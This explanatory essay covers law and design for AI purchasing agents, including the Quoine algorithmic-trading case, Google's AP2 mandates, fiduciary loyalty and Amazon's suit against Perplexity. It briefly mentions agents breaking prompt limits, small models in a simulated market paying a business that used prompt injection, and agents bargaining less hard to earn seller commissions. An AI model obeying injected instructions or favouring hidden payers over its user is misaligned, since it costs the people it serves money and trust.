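Singapore's highest court considered the question in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it through its own program, as did B2C2, a trading firm. In April 2017 a fault stopped Quoine's program from posting new orders, which left the exchange with very few offers. B2C2's programmer had set a price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether for such shortages, when the market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, buying Ether for them at whatever price was available.

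B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,092 Bitcoin, when at the market rate it would have received about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which applies when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows of the mistake (*Algorithmic Contracts*). Quoine argued that its customers would never knowingly have paid such prices. A majority of four judges, including Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, rejected the argument and held Quoine liable (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020).

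The first of the majority's two reasons was that nobody had made a mistake about a term of the contract. The price was 250 times the normal rate, but the programs had worked as designed, and the customers' mistake was an assumption about how the exchange operated. Asia Law Network notes that this left it to Quoine's programmer to set limits that would block such trades.

The second reason concerned the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, which the judges examined because the programs followed fixed rules. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, Quoine had to show that the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and that he acted to take advantage of this. The majority found that he had no such knowledge.

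The trial court had considered only what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal extended the period to the moment the contract was formed. A trader who wrote a program in good faith and later learns that it is exploiting a broken exchange can't leave it running and rely on not having known when he wrote it.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of them. His approach protects people from absurd prices regardless of what the programmer had in mind, but it makes it less certain that completed trades will stand.

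The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* distinguishes deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, from systems that don't. B2C2's programmer chose the figure of 10, so a court could ask him why. If a language model offers to buy a $1,000 sofa for $10, nobody chose that figure. The people who trained the model didn't know about the sofa, and the principal may have written only "Get me a good price."

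One suggestion during UNCITRAL's drafting was that a person's state of mind could be inferred from how they designed the system and the circumstances in which they used it. A prompt such as "Find pricing errors and buy before the seller notices" would then be strong evidence against the principal. A log showing that the agent wrote "This looks like a typo" before accepting would be more difficult, because a court would have to decide whether the principal should have known that too. The Quoine test could also discourage supervision, because a principal who reads her agent's messages as they arrive learns more that a court can hold against her.

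### A mandate that other parties can check

A price limit would have prevented Quoine's loss. But the other side can't see a limit written in a prompt, and the model may break it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, turns some of a user's limits into signed records that a merchant and the payment companies can verify. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

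AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol* defines two such records. A Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant, while a Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both are narrower than the mandate a principal gives a negotiator, because they leave out strategy and anything that ordinary software can't test.

When the user is present, the merchant signs the final basket. The user then sees it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code so that a language model can't change what it shows. She approves the basket, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software adds her digital signature. The signed record includes a hash, a short string calculated from the basket's contents. If anyone later changes the price or swaps an item, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must reject the order.

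A user who will be absent signs "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a final basket. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a pair of limited-edition sneakers. The user names the product and the merchant, sets a maximum of $200, and gives permission that expires after an hour. Only one agent can use the permission, because it contains a code tied to that agent. The agent finds the sneakers for $199 and signs the final order itself. The merchant checks the product and its own name against the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the card details checks the amount.

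A user can also limit the total spent over several purchases, how often the agent may buy and the dates on which it may pay. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so the agent can't exceed them even if a seller persuades it to try. The limits could also affect who bears a loss under Article 8. A merchant that has received a signed list of acceptable products can hardly claim it had no reason to suspect an order for something else.

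In the sneaker example, a price of $199 passes the checks even if the agent could have paid $150. The conditions work best for products with an identification number. AP2 gives the example of a user who wants concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can verify the price, but "close" is a matter of judgement. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request can ask the user to confirm, and the purchase then waits for her answer.

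The spending limit stays with the payment companies, so the seller can't simply ask for that amount. But the protocol lets merchants process their own payments. A merchant that does this could see the limit when it checks the payment and remember it for the user's next purchase.

In one version of the protocol, the company that provides the agent signs instead of the user. The record then shows what the company claims the user approved, which is weaker evidence if the user and the company later disagree. The protocol also forbids an agent from using the same open mandate for a second order until the first has been rejected, but it makes the agent responsible for following this rule, even though it elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker.

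The current version of AP2 also doesn't cover one agent passing a mandate to another, as might happen if a personal assistant hired a specialist negotiator. Nor does it determine who should win a dispute, although the signed records can serve as evidence.

### Limits, approvals and cancellations

A spending cap, a ratification window and a right to cancel all protect the principal, but at different times:

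| Safeguard | Delay | Loss it can prevent | Loss it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Practically none | Paying more than the cap | Overpaying below the cap, or buying the wrong thing |
| Ratification within six hours | Up to six hours before the sale | Any bad deal the principal recognises | Bad deals that look good, and good deals that another buyer takes meanwhile |
| Right to cancel within 14 days | None before the sale, but the seller can't rely on it for 14 days | Problems that appear after delivery | Return costs, and anything that can't be returned |

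Suppose an agent makes 1,000 purchases a year. In ten of them it would spend $50 more than its limit, and in another 20 it would buy a $50 item that is useless to its principal. The possible loss is $1,500. A cap prevents $500 of it without delaying any purchases. If the principal approved every purchase, she could prevent the whole loss, but at ten seconds each she would spend almost three hours reading, and every purchase would have to wait for her. If she combined the cap with a right to cancel, and returning an item cost $8, she would avoid $1,340 of the loss with no delay. This assumes that she notices the useless items in time, which is easier after they are delivered.

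Ratification makes more sense for purchases that are expensive or impossible to undo, such as a house. The parties also need to agree on what happens if the principal doesn't answer. If silence counts as approval, a busy principal has no real protection. If it counts as refusal, she will lose some good deals while she is asleep.

A buyer's right to cancel costs sellers money, and they will presumably recover some of it through higher prices. The right would also be unworkable in fast markets, where a buyer could wait 14 days and cancel only if the price had fallen.

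European Union law lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases from businesses within 14 days, with exceptions such as concert tickets for a set date. Rules written for AI agents are at an earlier stage. The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts model laws, adopted guiding principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025, but they bind nobody unless a legislature adopts them. It is also preparing standard terms for automated deals between businesses, but the May 2026 draft, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), didn't yet have the institute's approval. The European Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, a new consumer law, for the last quarter of the year. Any proposal would still need the agreement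 of the European Parliament and the member states.

### What loyalty would require

A signed mandate proves what an agent was allowed to do, but not that it tried to get its user a good deal. Krier's imagined "personal advocate" would also have a fiduciary's duty of loyalty. Human agents generally have this duty, which requires them to act in the client's interest, keep the client's secrets and refuse hidden payments from the other side.

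Software can't owe a duty, because in UNCITRAL's words automated systems are tools with "no independent will or legal personality". The duty would have to fall on the company that supplies the agent. If a woman used the agent to buy a bicycle, the company would have to hide her $100 limit from sellers, tell her about any payment it receives from them and not steer her towards those who pay. It would also have to make sure the agent reports its actions truthfully.

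A loyal agent can still be a weak negotiator. In Project Deal, Haiku got Celine $27 less for her bicycle than Opus did, but nothing suggests that Haiku was serving the buyer. A duty of loyalty wouldn't have got her the extra $27, though it might oblige a company to tell customers that its cheaper agent gets worse prices.

Even a small payment from the seller can create a serious conflict of interest. Suppose the company behind the bicycle buyer's agent earns a 5% commission from the seller. If the price rises from $75 to $95, the company earns $1 more while its customer pays $20 more. Over a million such sales, the company would earn an extra $1 million, which gives it a reason to let its agents bargain less hard.

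When one company supplies both sides' agents, it may hold both reservation prices. It could use them well, for example by setting the price halfway between them, as Cognizant's arbiter does. But if a shop makes 10,000 sales a year through the company and a customer buys one bicycle, the company has more to lose by disappointing the shop than the customer. AP2 permits such arrangements because it allows one entity to play every role in a transaction, so a merchant could supply the agent that shops for its customer.

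Disclosing the conflict helps only a little, because the customer can't tell from a single purchase what a loyal agent would have paid. An auditor could learn more by having the company's agents buy the same goods from sellers that pay commission and sellers that don't. If the agents regularly pay more to the first group, the commissions may be influencing how they negotiate.

### The case for agent advocates, and the objections

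*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes avoiding the conflict by changing who controls the agent. A "platform agent" belongs to a company that runs a large online service or is trying to replace one. Kapoor and colleagues expect such agents to increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. An "agent advocate" is under the user's control and promotes their interests, even against the platform.

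An advocate could resist tracking and take over some of the work of leaving a platform, which keeps people on ones they dislike. It could also coordinate with other users' advocates to move a group to a rival service together. It might also decide whether an article is worth paying for, and at what price. To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues want the public to have access to computing power and capable models that platforms don't own. They also call for open technical standards and for rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

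One objection is cost, since an agent that takes no money from sellers has to get it from users or taxpayers. In Project Deal, using the stronger model saved buyers $2.45 per purchase. If an agent costs $10 a month and saves its user that much each time, she needs to make 49 purchases a year to break even. Many people buy less than that through an agent and would choose a free one, whoever pays for it.

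Companies may also fear liability. If they had to compensate users for every bad deal, they might demand human approval so often that the agent was no longer fast. Liability for clear breaches is more manageable. If an agent exceeds its limit by $50 in one deal out of 1,000, full compensation averages five cents per deal. A single ruinous contract could cost far more, so companies would probably want insurance or a cap on payouts. Making them pay for mediocre bargaining would be harder, because a court would have to work out what price a better agent would have achieved.

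The most direct objection to giving everyone a representative is unequal access. A loyal agent can still be weak, and wealthy users will be able to buy agents that are both loyal and capable. If legal duties raise the price of agents, some people will have none. Running a model at home gives the user control, but a model small enough for an ordinary computer may be easy to fool. In Microsoft's simulated market, Qwen3-4B often sent every payment to a business that used prompt injection. Public funding for capable models would reduce this gap, but the government would then have to make sure that those agents stayed loyal to their users in disputes with the government.

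### Whether a platform can refuse the agent

A loyal and capable agent is of little use if the shop blocks it. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon accused Perplexity of accessing accounts covertly, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity answered that Amazon objected to AI agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

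The case depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of a violation, because Perplexity had continued after Amazon told it to stop. She relied on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, in which a company kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook objected. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the matter.

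On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the court as holding that the relevant person was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers". The court also thought a ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Its reasoning resembles UNCITRAL's rule on attribution, although the two concern different areas of law. Both treat the agent's action as the user's, who gains the right to send an agent and must answer for what it buys.

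The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking law and a similar Californian one. It did not establish a right of access. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that the holding depends on the facts presented. Those facts included that the assistant took screenshots of the user's browser and sent them from her computer to Perplexity's servers, which replied with instructions. A court could reach a different result for an agent that worked differently.

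Platforms have other ways to keep agents out. In *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, The Fashion Law expects them to rely more on their terms of service. They can also block agents technically, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse assistant in September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A shop may therefore refuse to serve a customer's agent even if sending it breaks no hacking law.

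Amazon also amended its lawsuit, alleging that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026), a federal judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon can now try to prove those claims, but the ruling doesn't establish that Perplexity broke the law.

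A shop can have good reasons to be careful, since a faulty or hijacked agent inside a customer's account could do serious damage. The shop could ask agents to identify themselves and present a signed mandate before they buy anything. AP2 lets a merchant rely on a list of trusted agent providers, which could exclude a small company's agent or one that a user runs at home. It also lets users sign the mandate with their own credentials, so a shop could confirm that a customer had agreed to a purchase without having to approve the company behind her agent.
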